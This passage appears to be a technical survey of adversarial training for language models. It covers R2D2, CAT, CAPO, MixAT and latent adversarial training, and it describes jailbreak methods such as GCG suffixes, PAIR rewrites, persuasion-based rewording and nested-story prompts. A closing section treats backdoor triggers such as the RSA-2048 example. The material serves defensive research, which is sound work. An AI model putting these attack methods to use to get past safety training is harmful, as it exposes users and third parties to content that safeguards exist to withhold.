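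R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, was the first method to make discrete search work in training. Mazeika and colleagues published it with HarmBench in 2024. It uses GCG on the stored pool of prompts described earlier, and replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep the attacks varied. For an attacked prompt x′, with harmful target string t and refusal r, it adds two losses:

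away loss: −log(1 − p(t | x′))
toward loss: −log p(r | x′)

The away loss lowers the probability of the harmful string, and the toward loss raises the probability of the refusal. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

Training to lower the probability of a harmful answer is right for any prompt in the set, but the loss that raises the probability of a refusal also assumes that the request should still be refused after the attacker has added tokens to it. In principle, those tokens could make a harmful request harmless. The search is unlikely to produce such tokens, because it keeps the strings that make a harmful answer more likely.

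Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) and 5 backward passes (gradient calculations) for each adversarial example in R2D2, which uses five GCG steps of 513 forward passes each. Their own attack on token embeddings uses ten forward and ten backward passes. R2D2 already saves a great deal of computation by reusing its pool. It makes 500 updates with eight attacked prompts in each, or 4,000 in total. Building these from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would take about 1,300 hours on one A100, a data-centre processor. The whole training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours.

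The method worked well against GCG itself. The trained 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 5.9%, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for the two Llama 2 chat models that had been the most robust. Gains were smaller against attacks that don't look like GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in readable English. PAIR still succeeded on 40% of the 40 harmful requests that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. They also found that the model refused "Tell me how to build a bomb" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please explain to me", and that it refused some harmless requests phrased as commands.

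A polite rewording isn't in the set of strings added to the end of the original request, so the objective didn't train the model to withstand it. Fu and Wang (2026) make this limit explicit in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They write R2D2's inner problem as maximising over a "search space of jailbreak prompts" and note that the choice of attack determines that space. Mądry and colleagues, working with images, chose the set first and then looked for an attack that could search it, whereas a developer working with text picks an attack and gets whatever set it searches.

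### Short strings in training, long strings in attack

An attacker can also just add more tokens. There are vastly more 120-token strings than 20-token strings, and searching them at every training update takes more time and memory. Fu and colleagues argue that to resist added strings of length M, it is enough to train on shorter ones whose length grows like √M.

Their theory concerns a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with the nonlinear parts removed. Its prompt is a list of N worked examples, each a point with its correct value under some linear rule, followed by a new point whose value it has to predict. The attacker adds M more examples and may move each of these points by up to ε in l2 norm. This brings back a norm ball, which Fu and colleagues justify by the fact that a token swap has a fixed size of √2. For a model trained against M_train altered examples and attacked with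 M_test, they prove that the error is at most of order

d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

where d is the number of coordinates of each point. The last term depends on M_test only through the ratio √M_test / M_train. If the attacker goes from 100 altered examples to 400, the defender can keep the term constant by going from 10 to 20.

The bound describes how the error grows, but it doesn't show that the error is small. Written out in full, the bound is always at least four times the error of a model that ignores the prompt and predicts zero. The case for short training therefore depends on the experiments.

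Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with strings of 5 to 120. On all five, GCG's success rate rose with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the lengths of the attack and training strings, with correlations above 0.7. Success would presumably also track the plain ratio of the two lengths, so the correlations don't single out the square root. The more convincing result is that training on 20 tokens cut the success rate by at least 30% in every experiment, even for strings of 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training on 50 tokens.

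Two attacks that don't add a string to the end of the prompt gave very different results. DeepInception wraps the request in a nested story. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on 100 harmful requests.

| Tokens added in training | PAIR, Vicuna | PAIR, Qwen2.5 | DeepInception, Vicuna | DeepInception, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% | 76% | 89% |
| 5 | 53% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
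| 10 | 48% | 17% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 55% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Training with only five tokens of meaningless text gave considerable protection against attacks in plain English, so the model learns something more general than how to ignore odd strings. But longer strings gave no further protection against PAIR, which rewrites requests in plain English. A developer who wants a model to resist rewritten requests would do better to add them to the search than to lengthen the strings.

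### Whether defence keeps pace with attack

Jain and colleagues (2023) suggested that, for text, a limit on the attacker's compute should replace the norm limit. A compute limit applies to every kind of attack, and the attacker's compute can be compared directly with the defender's. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues made that comparison in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024).

To get a clear success criterion, they turned language models into classifiers that decide, for example, whether an email is spam or whether two passwords match. The attacker adds ten tokens chosen by GCG. As before, the attack must not change the correct label. For two of the six tasks it can't, by construction, and for the others the researchers checked a random sample by hand. In each round of training, they ran the attack on 200 new examples against the current model, added the results to a pool, and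 trained on a mixture of the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

They then asked how much more computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate when the defender uses more for training. At every model size they studied, the attacker's computation had to grow less than in proportion to the defender's, so if both sides double their computation, the attacker gains. The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models. If that trend continued far enough, attacking would take more computation than defending, but this extrapolates beyond the largest models the researchers adversarially trained, which had about 12 billion parameters.

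The location of the added tokens mattered as much as the budget. In each case, the attacker used the same search to add ten tokens of the same kind. When the tokens were inserted nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, training did not reliably protect any model.

It is less clear how well larger models' robustness transfers from one attack to another. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, the first version of the study, Howe, Zajac and colleagues trained models on random tokens and then attacked them with GCG. Models with more than 100 million parameters resisted well, while smaller ones did poorly. The version published at ICML in 2025 reports instead that small models gained more from this training than large ones.

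A model's size alone does not protect it from attack. Howe and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more robust without safety training, and Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of chat models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

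Where larger models seem harder to attack, it is partly because they take more computation to run. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a GCG attack took 19.8 times as much computation against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion, while jailbreaks built from templates took only 2.7 times as much. The larger model needs roughly 14 times as much computation per token, which accounts for most of the GCG increase. The templates therefore succeeded with fewer tokens run through the larger model than through the smaller one.

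The balance that Howe and colleagues measured also depends on how the defender searches. Discrete search has the advantage of training the model on prompts an attacker could actually submit, but finding them uses most of the defender's compute. Howe and colleagues expect that a more efficient search, through the vectors inside the model, might shift the balance towards the defender.

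## Training against perturbed token embeddings

A small gradient step from the embedding of "cat" lands on a point that belongs to no token, and discrete searches such as GCG use most of their computation to get back to real tokens. Continuous adversarial training does not require the search to return to real tokens. The attacker may move every embedding a short distance in any direction, and the model processes the moved vectors even though no typed prompt could produce them. PGD can therefore be applied to embeddings as it is to pixels.

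Early users of this method wanted more accurate models rather than safer ones. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model used mostly for classifying text, on examples with small adversarial changes to their word embeddings. They kept the original labels, on the assumption that a small change preserves the meaning. Their algorithm runs several PGD steps and averages the weight gradients from all of them into a single update, so every attacked version of an example contributes to training. BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa, a larger model, rose only from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are small, but on images adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data. SMART, another method from that period, used embedding attacks to make a model's output vary smoothly around each input, and Xhonneux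 and colleagues report that it also improved results on new data.

### A ball around each token

Xhonneux and colleagues turned this into a defence against jailbreaks in 2024, with an algorithm they call CAT. It starts from a harmful request x of n tokens, with embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ), and allows this set of changes:

S(x) = {(δ₁, …, δₙ) : ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i}

Each token's perturbation has its own l2 ball of radius ε, so the total perturbation can be larger for a long request than for a short one. With 25 tokens and ε = 0.05, its l2 norm can reach √25 × 0.05 = 0.25, measured in units of the average length of the model's token embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues report radii of 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, 0.075 for Zephyr 7B, and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma 2B and Phi-3 Mini, though their table of settings lists 0.3 for CAT on Gemma 2B and Phi-3 Mini.

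The attack takes ten steps towards a given harmful reply t:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇_δ log p(t | E(x) + δ))

This is a targeted attack, unlike the usual one on image classifiers. Training then combines three losses, where r is the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that" and a is a good answer to an ordinary request q:

toward loss: −log p(r | E(x) + δ)
away loss: log p(t | E(x) + δ)
utility loss: −log p(a | q)

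The utility loss has weight 1, and the other two losses have weight 0.5 each. Training uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

R2D2 has the same three parts, but its away loss is −log(1 − p(t)), which flattens out as the harmful reply becomes unlikely. At p(t) = 0.01, a small change in log p(t) changes R2D2's loss only about a hundredth as much as CAT's. CAT's away loss has no minimum, and a given drop in log p(t) lowers it by the same amount however small p(t) becomes. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the resulting models stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch off the away loss once it falls below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%), and do the same with the toward loss below 0.5. They also tried R2D2's away loss with their embedding attacks, but could not find a model that was both robust and still useful.

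### A target relative to the original model

CAPO, the second algorithm in the same paper, needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies more strongly than a frozen copy of the original model does. If p₀ gives the frozen copy's probabilities, CAPO computes

h = log [p(r | E(x) + δ) / p(t | E(x) + δ)] − log [p₀(r | x) / p₀(t | x)]

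and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². The first term measures how strongly the model in training prefers the refusal to the harmful reply under attack. The second measures how strongly the original model prefers it without an attack.

For Gemma, β is 0.25, so the loss is lowest at h = 2. If the original model favours the refusal by 100 to 1 on the plain request, the target odds on the attacked request are about 740 to 1, since e² is about 7.4. A smaller β would make the target h larger.

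The loss rises again if h overshoots its target, so training does not keep pushing h past it. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this tie to the original model keeps a model trained with CAPO from refusing everything, which lets them drop the utility loss. The frozen copy always receives the request without the attack. When they also gave it the attacked version, in a related form of preference training, training became unstable.

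### What CAT costs and which attacks it stops

R2D2 needs about 128 times as many passes through the model as CAT does to find one attack. A weight update for Mistral on one A100 processor took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2. R2D2's update took 490 times as long, but its batches were four times as large, so it took about 120 times as long per example.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of ASR. Each cell in the table gives the ASR before training, after CAT and, for two of the models, after CAPO. AutoDAN generates jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The last column shows results for an attack that fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance before making the request.

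| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 / 5 / 17.5% | 12.5 / 5 / 5% | 27.5 / 15 / 12.5% | 42 / 0 / 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25 / 5 / 0% | 12.5 / 2.5 / 0% | 40 / 40 / 0% | 85 / 0 / 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 / 17.5% | 65 / 0% | 90 / 77.5% | 100 / 0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 / 5% | 60 / 0% | 87.5 / 10% | 97.5 / 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 / 5% | 10 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |

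CAT cut the success rates of GCG and AutoDAN on every model, although training included neither attack. It was much less consistent against PAIR's rewritten requests, lowering their success rate a great deal on Zephyr, a little on Mistral, and not at all on Phi-3.

The measured loss of usefulness depends heavily on the test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, no model lost more than four points. Zephyr's score for open-ended conversation fell from 7.28 to 5.51 out of ten. Fu and Wang later ran CAT and had a language model compare the models' replies, before and after training, with those of an older reference model. A newer version of Mistral won 91% of these comparisons before training and 16% afterwards, even though Fu and Wang had loosened the cut-offs on the two adversarial losses to protect usefulness. With the original cut-offs it won 12%. Qwen2.5 lost much less, going from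 91% to 77%. A developer who checked only multiple-choice scores could miss most of this damage.

The improvement against jailbreaks depends on the search for adversarial embeddings, not just on extra training in refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this by training Gemma and Phi-3 with the preference loss but without attacks. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a change of one request in each case. A second preference loss did no better.

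The search for a perturbation can apparently be very short. Training Gemma with a single attack step as long as the radius lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps. On images, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training produced a network that failed completely against PGD. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the single-step Gemma was tested against GCG and not against a longer search over the perturbations allowed in training.

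Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG, and suggest using the first as a stand-in for the second because it takes less compute to measure. Their p-value, the probability of so strong a correlation if the two were unrelated, is 0.0075. For four data points, the p-value is 1 minus the correlation, which fits these figures, while five points would have given about 0.001. The correlation therefore comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. It suggests that stronger training of one model helps against both attacks, but provides little evidence about whether the stand-in would work across different models or training methods.

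### Why transfer to real prompts needs explaining

CAT's attacker moves the token embeddings of a request within small balls, which contain almost no text edits. Withstanding this attacker therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand edited text, so the transfer to real prompts needs an explanation. Zhu and colleagues called their own embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no edit can. Such an attacker would account for transfer only if it could also make every text edit, since a model that withstands every change in a set also withstands every change in any subset.

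*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating text by gradually removing noise from embeddings, examined the token embeddings of eight pretrained language models. More than 94% of token pairs were nearly at right angles, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, which for these pairs is between 1.34 and 1.48. If only the first embedding has length 1, the distance is still at least about 0.99, whatever the length of the second.

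CAT's reported radii are 0.05 to 0.1 on the same scale, so swapping one typical token for another takes a change at least 13 times larger than the attacker may make. A token whose embedding has the same length as the original's falls inside a ball of radius 0.1 only if the cosine between the two embeddings exceeds 0.995. Tokens with similar meanings have higher cosines than typical pairs, but Jia and colleagues find that each token has only a few close neighbours. CAT's balls therefore contain almost no other tokens, unless the models Xhonneux and colleagues trained have very different embeddings.

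CAT's set also excludes any prompt whose length differs from the original request's. If a request has 12 tokens and GCG adds 20, the attacked prompt has 32 embeddings, while every point in CAT's set has 12, whatever the radius. A rewritten request from PAIR usually differs in length too.

Enlarging the balls would let the attacker change what the prompt asks. At a radius of about 1.5, the attacker could replace nearly any token with nearly any other and turn a question about bombs into one about cakes, for which a refusal is the wrong answer. No model could withstand an attack with an unlimited radius. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, their attack drove the loss on the harmful replies to zero for every model, whether or not it had been adversarially trained. This result provides a check on the search that attacks on text lack. If the embedding attack fails within the training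 radius, the limit is stopping it, since it always succeeds without one.

So CAT's robustness to real prompts is an empirical finding, and each kind of attack needs its own test. Added tokens change the later layers' activations at the positions where the model starts its reply, and small coordinated changes to the request's embeddings can do the same. A plausible explanation for the robustness is that both attacks push those activations in similar directions, so training against one helps against the other. A reworded request might push them in a different direction, which would fit the uneven results against PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments don't test this explanation.

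### A theory for linear transformers

Fu and Wang (2026) study the question with a mathematical model. They start from the simplified transformer that Fu and colleagues used for their square-root result. It reads N worked examples of a linear rule and predicts the value at a new point. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix W, which multiplies each example's point before the transformer processes it. During training, the attacker can move each embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last M points by up to ρ each, before the embedding step. This setup reproduces the gap between CAT's training attacks and real prompts, and is simple enough to prove results about.

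They prove that the error under the test attack is at most of order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. For a given W, a larger training radius ε makes the first term smaller. So in this model, training against changes to the embeddings does limit the damage from changes to the inputs.

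The case of a single dimension shows how. Let each point be one number with variance 1, let W be a single number w, and let the prompt be very long. The trained model then estimates the slope of the rule from the examples and predicts

estimated slope × w² / (w² + ε²) × new point

The middle factor is 1 without adversarial training and one half when ε equals w. An attacker who tampers with the examples distorts the estimated slope. A factor of one half halves the effect of that distortion, but it also halves the correct part of the prediction. The model gains robustness by relying less on its prompt, and with a very large ε it would ignore the prompt and always predict zero.

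The bound does not distinguish this useless model from a good one. Its constant is the total variance of the inputs, which is twice the error of always predicting zero. The proof discards the term that would have lowered the bound for correct predictions, so the bound never falls below the error a model could achieve by ignoring its input. The theorem shows only that one part of a loose upper bound shrinks as ε grows, not that the error shrinks.

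Another gap is that Fu and Wang treat W as fixed when they find the best values for the other weights. They analyse an upper bound on the training loss, because the loss itself is hard to solve. In the one-dimensional case, the lowest value of this bound is 2ε² / (w² + ε²). If the radius ε is fixed but the embeddings can grow, training could reduce the bound further by making w larger. The factor w² / (w² + ε²) would then return towards 1, and the protection would disappear.

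This one-layer linear model is also far simpler than a chatbot, and its test attacker can move existing points but can't add new ones. A change of size ρ to a point moves its embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value of W. If ε is larger than that, the training balls contain every test attack, so robustness transfers. The theory explains transfer most fully in this case, but it is also the case least like practice, because real token swaps lie far outside CAT's balls.

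The bound is lower when no singular value is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang penalise the spread of the singular values by adding β · Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)² to the training objective, where σ̄ is their average. They call the result ER-CAT and compare it with CAT on six models. In the table, usefulness is the share of comparisons won against the reference model, and the attack columns give the average success rate over five attempts.

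| Model | Usefulness, CAT → ER-CAT | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 36.7% → 65.1% | 12.6% → 16.4% | 7.8% → 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.8% → 29.1% | 7.4% → 7.6% | 12.2% → 16.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 67.5% → 65.8% | 23.6% → 15.6% | 13.4% → 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.7% → 29.7% | 3.4% → 2.4% | 5.0% → 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1% → 74.1% | 20.6% → 16.8% | 15.2% → 13.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 40.4% | 18.0% → 16.0% | 4.4% → 3.6% |

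The two attacks succeeded more often on every model whose usefulness rose and less often on every model whose usefulness fell, so no model improved on both counts. Some of these exchanges still look attractive, such as Vicuna's large gain in usefulness and Llama 2's gain in robustness. But a developer could get a similar pattern by changing how heavily CAT weights the adversarial losses, and the comparison did change that weight, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. Fu and Wang also varied the strength of the new penalty fivefold on two models and saw no consistent effect, which they attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients. So it isn't clear that the penalty caused the differences. It added only about one and a half to three and a half minutes to training runs of six to 16 minutes, so it is at least quick to try.

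### Balls around reworded requests

If CAT protects poorly against rewording, a natural response is to put reworded requests into the search. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, do this with PAP, a method that rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, for instance by presenting it as an inquiry from a worried professional. PAP needs no gradient search, so it is cheap. MixAT first rewrites the harmful request and then runs CAT's ten-step attack on the embeddings of the new version. With R(x) for the set of rewritten requests, its perturbation set is

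{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}

Half the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals, with embedding attacks on both. Many of the perturbation balls now surround prompts that an attacker might realistically send and that lie outside the ball around the original request.

MixAT trains against rewritten requests and perturbed embeddings in combination. An alternative, which Dékány and colleagues call DualAT, trains on each separately. This resembles Tramèr and Boneh's approach to noise and rotations on images, where an attacker could still cause extra errors by combining a weaker version of each.

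The next table compares these methods on Zephyr, again with 40 requests. The fourth column of figures gives the share of requests for which at least one of seven kinds of prompt worked. These kinds include the plain request, GCG and human-written jailbreaks. The last column comes from XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests that a cautious model might misclassify as harmful.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
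|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT, retrained | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten requests only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Each method alone has a different weakness. Training on rewritten requests protects well against rewording, but GCG still succeeds 55% of the time. CAT does better against GCG but worse against PAIR. An attacker who can try every attack finds whichever weakness remains, so all three older approaches fail on at least two-thirds of the requests.

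DualAT and MixAT differ by only three requests here, but Dékány and colleagues repeated the comparison with different shares of rewritten requests, from 10% to 90%. The share of requests on which at least one attack worked was lower for MixAT at eight of the nine settings, often by a wide margin. With 30% of requests rewritten, for example, it was 10% for MixAT and 65% for DualAT. The researchers think the combination covers more of the space of possible attacks. There is less evidence for that explanation than for the result, because it is based on comparing the embeddings of a handful of example prompts.

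MixAT's advantage over CAT holds for larger and newer models. On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded for 92.5% of requests with CAT and 15% with MixAT. The figures were 82.5% and 7.5% on Qwen2.5 32B, 82.5% and 25% on Llama 3 8B, and 95% and 52.5% on Mistral. The paper's summary describes MixAT's rate as below 20%, but it was higher on Llama 3 8B and Mistral.

Attack success rates vary randomly between runs, so a single figure is unreliable. Dékány and colleagues ran the attacks three times on the released CAT version of Zephyr, and PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported 10%. For PAIR against R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues give 40% in the text and 60% in a table, while Dékány and colleagues measured 7.5%. The total across all attacks also varied for CAT, between 40% and 70%, but for MixAT it stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%. A 20-point difference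 in PAIR's success rate may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between CAT and MixAT is too large and consistent for that. The gap also held on a larger set of 240 requests, where at least one of a group of attacks that excluded GCG succeeded on 56.2% of requests for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

Both papers trained models with weights rounded to four bits to save memory, and this rounding accounts for part of the measured robustness. When Dékány and colleagues trained and tested Zephyr without rounding, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 67.5% to 90% for CAT and from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT.

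Generating new attacks during training helped here too. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of MixAT's attacks in advance against the original model, the share rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. This version was still far better than CAT, so the wider perturbation set helps even when the attacks aren't updated as the model changes.

MixAT also takes less compute than CAT because it makes 300 updates instead of 760. Training Zephyr took eight A100-hours with MixAT and 13 with CAT, while Mazeika and colleagues report 128 for R2D2. A full CAT run therefore takes about a tenth of the compute of an R2D2 run, a much smaller saving than the compute per attack suggests. Adding GCG strings to one training example in ten raised MixAT's training time on a single H200, a newer processor, from about two hours to 16. It also reduced GCG's success rate on Zephyr from 12.5%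 to 2.5%, so a developer who wants that improvement has to go back to using discrete search.

Models trained with MixAT refuse many harmless requests. On XSTest, Zephyr answered 74% of these requests after training, and repeated runs with other random seeds ranged from 63% to 88%. The share that Llama 3 answered fell from 98% to 40%, and Qwen2.5 14B's fell from 99% to 40%. Llama 3's score for open-ended conversation also fell, from 73 to 56 out of 100.

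A developer can soften these effects without retraining by giving up some robustness. Both CAT and MixAT leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction to add to them. Dékány and colleagues multiplied this correction by factors from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr. Larger factors made the model harder to attack but less useful, and above 1 it refused far too much. For MixAT, factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

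## Training against perturbed hidden layers

MixAT trains on reworded requests because its developers knew that people reword requests and had a program that could do it. But some failures have a trigger that no developer can write down. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discusses an example from Paul Christiano. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored, and then does something disastrous. Adversarial training would never reveal the fault, because a search for bad inputs would have to factor the number. The model would still fail once somebody published the factors.

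Any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce causes the same problem. In 2019, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would have been such a trigger, and nobody knew whether a proof existed.

### From inputs to internal states

Hubinger reports that Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing one, which is easier. For example, the adversary could describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and the approach relaxed adversarial training.

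The set of allowed descriptions must be broad enough that the adversary can easily find one that exposes a bad model, but narrow enough that a good model can easily behave acceptably under all of them. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not allowed, because it assumes the failure and so no model could pass.

Hubinger also weights each description by how likely it is to come true. Write α for a description and x for an input that the model meets in use. He approximates the chance of unacceptable behaviour by

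max_α P(α is true of x) · P(unacceptable behaviour, given that α is true of x)

If one input in 10,000 contains the factors and the model fails on nine in ten of those, multiplying the two gives 0.00009. A description that never comes true contributes nothing, however badly the model would behave if it did. The hard part is estimating these probabilities for inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger would have a stronger version of the model make these estimates, with people involved, and thinks success depends heavily on tools for seeing what a model is computing.

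Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposes an adversary that is easier to program. He calls it the Surgeon, and it changes the model's hidden activations directly. If some activation works as a switch that turns on when the model recognises the factors, the Surgeon can turn it on without factoring anything. Training then teaches the model to behave well even when the switch is on. The method is called latent adversarial training (LAT) because hidden activations are also known as latent activations.

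Without limits, the Surgeon can always make the model fail. For example, if the model should never write "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations towards that word, and training against this teaches the model nothing useful. Jermyn would therefore keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers, let it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and cap the size of each change.

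A commenter on Jermyn's post objected to the cap. The activation that records the factors may be close to zero on every ordinary input and very large when they appear, in which case a small change won't make the model respond as if they were present. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. A limit on the l1 or l2 norm does this, while an l-infinity limit caps the change to each activation.

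### The same objective with the perturbation moved

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, put the two objectives side by side. Split the network into f, the layers up to some chosen point, and g, the layers after it. Then

ordinary: min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x + δ)), y)
latent: min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

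where the sum runs over the training examples and θ contains the weights of both parts. The two lines differ only in where δ is added. PGD can solve the inner problem in both, and the label y is the same. If f only looks up token embeddings, the second line describes an attack on embeddings, like those in CAT.

Training against perturbed hidden layers can weaken a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose the hidden layer has two activations. The first, h₁, is ordinary evidence for the right label, and the second, h₂, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model is right when the score h₁ − 5h₂ is positive. A clean example at (1, 0) scores 1, and the same example with the trigger scores −4. If the trigger is a long password, changing one character of a clean input leaves h₂ at 0, so a search over inputs gets no signal about which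 changes lead towards the trigger.

An attacker who may move the hidden state by an l2 distance of 0.3 can lower the score by 0.3 × √26, or about 1.53. The score falls from 1 to −0.53, mostly because the attacker has raised h₂ to 0.29. A training step at this attacked state moves the weight of −5 towards zero, so the trigger has less effect even though no training example contained it.

The radius determines how far this goes. With the other weight held at 1, the attacked score turns positive once the backdoor's weight reaches −3.1, but an input with the real trigger would still score −2.1. The radius must be at least 1 to cover the state that the trigger produces. The scale of the activation matters just as much. If the trigger sets h₂ to 100 and the backdoor's weight is −0.05, the damage is the same, but an attacker with radius 0.3 can lower the score only to 0.70. The objection about the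 cap therefore applies to an l2 budget too, unless the budget is large enough.

Distance in a hidden layer is hard to interpret because some activations vary much more than others, whereas all the pixels of a picture use one scale. Casper and colleagues therefore tried a normalised distance as well, which allows larger changes to activations that vary more across a batch. An activation that triggers a backdoor doesn't vary on clean data, so this rule alone would stop the attacker from changing it. To avoid this, they set a floor on the change allowed to such activations. The two distances didn't give clearly different results.

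### A threat model in which nobody attacks the hidden layers

In the camera example, the set S came from what an attacker could do to a picture. Casper and colleagues deliberately choose S without basing it on an expected attack. They perturb hidden activations, although they do not expect anyone to tamper with them and resistance to such tampering isn't their goal. Tampering of this kind would require access to the model's internals, and they describe it as simply a form of fine-tuning.

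The perturbation stands in for inputs that the developer has failed to foresee, such as backdoor triggers, new jailbreaks and very rare events. The developer hopes these inputs are easier to imitate inside the network, where representations are more compressed and abstract. A low worst-case loss on hidden-layer perturbations is therefore not enough to show that the method has worked. That requires tests on real inputs of kinds left out of training. Casper and colleagues name a false sense of security as the most likely harm from their work.

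### Untargeted attacks

Casper and colleagues compared input-space adversarial training, LAT, and training with random hidden perturbations the same size as LAT's. All their attacks are untargeted, so the search only raises the loss on the correct output. For each task, they implanted eight backdoors by training the model on poisoned data. They then trained it further on clean data with one of the three methods and tested it on clean data, held-out attacks and the backdoor triggers.

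For images, the researchers used ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. Four backdoors had a 64-by-64-pixel patch as the trigger, and four had a natural feature that already occurred in some pictures. The 18 held-out attacks came from a public collection of 20. The researchers removed the fast gradient sign method and PGD because both resemble the training attack.

They ran each method with several radii, saved models at several points in training, and plotted clean accuracy against robustness. On images, LAT produced every model on the frontier, which consists of the models that no other model beat on both measures. LAT's gain in the area under the frontier was 68% larger than input-space training's for both held-out attacks and patch backdoors, but only 1.5% larger for natural-feature backdoors.

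LAT perturbed the activations after ResNet-50's last convolutional block, so only an averaging step and the final linear layer came after the attack. That is about as close to the output as an attacker can get, and it is where Jermyn feared the task would become too easy. The norm limit seems to have prevented that here. Input-space training did worse. Some runs helped, but in most runs, most of the saved models were less robust to the 18 attacks than before training.

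The gains on text were much smaller. The second task was to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and each of its backdoors was a single mislabelled sentence, repeated 250 times in the training data. On this task, LAT's gain was 1.1% larger for adversarial examples written by people and 1.0% larger for the backdoors. LAT was ahead mainly among models that balanced clean and robust performance. "Input-space" describes the rival method only loosely, because for text that method perturbed token embeddings.

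The comparison favours LAT in one respect, because Casper and colleagues tried many layers and chose one with high clean and robust performance, whereas input-space training has no layer to choose. For the text classifier, they chose layer 3 of 24 by repeating the experiment on human-written attacks across layers. A gain of 1.1% could come partly from picking the best of many layers, but the 68% gain on images is unlikely to be explained this way because it is so large.

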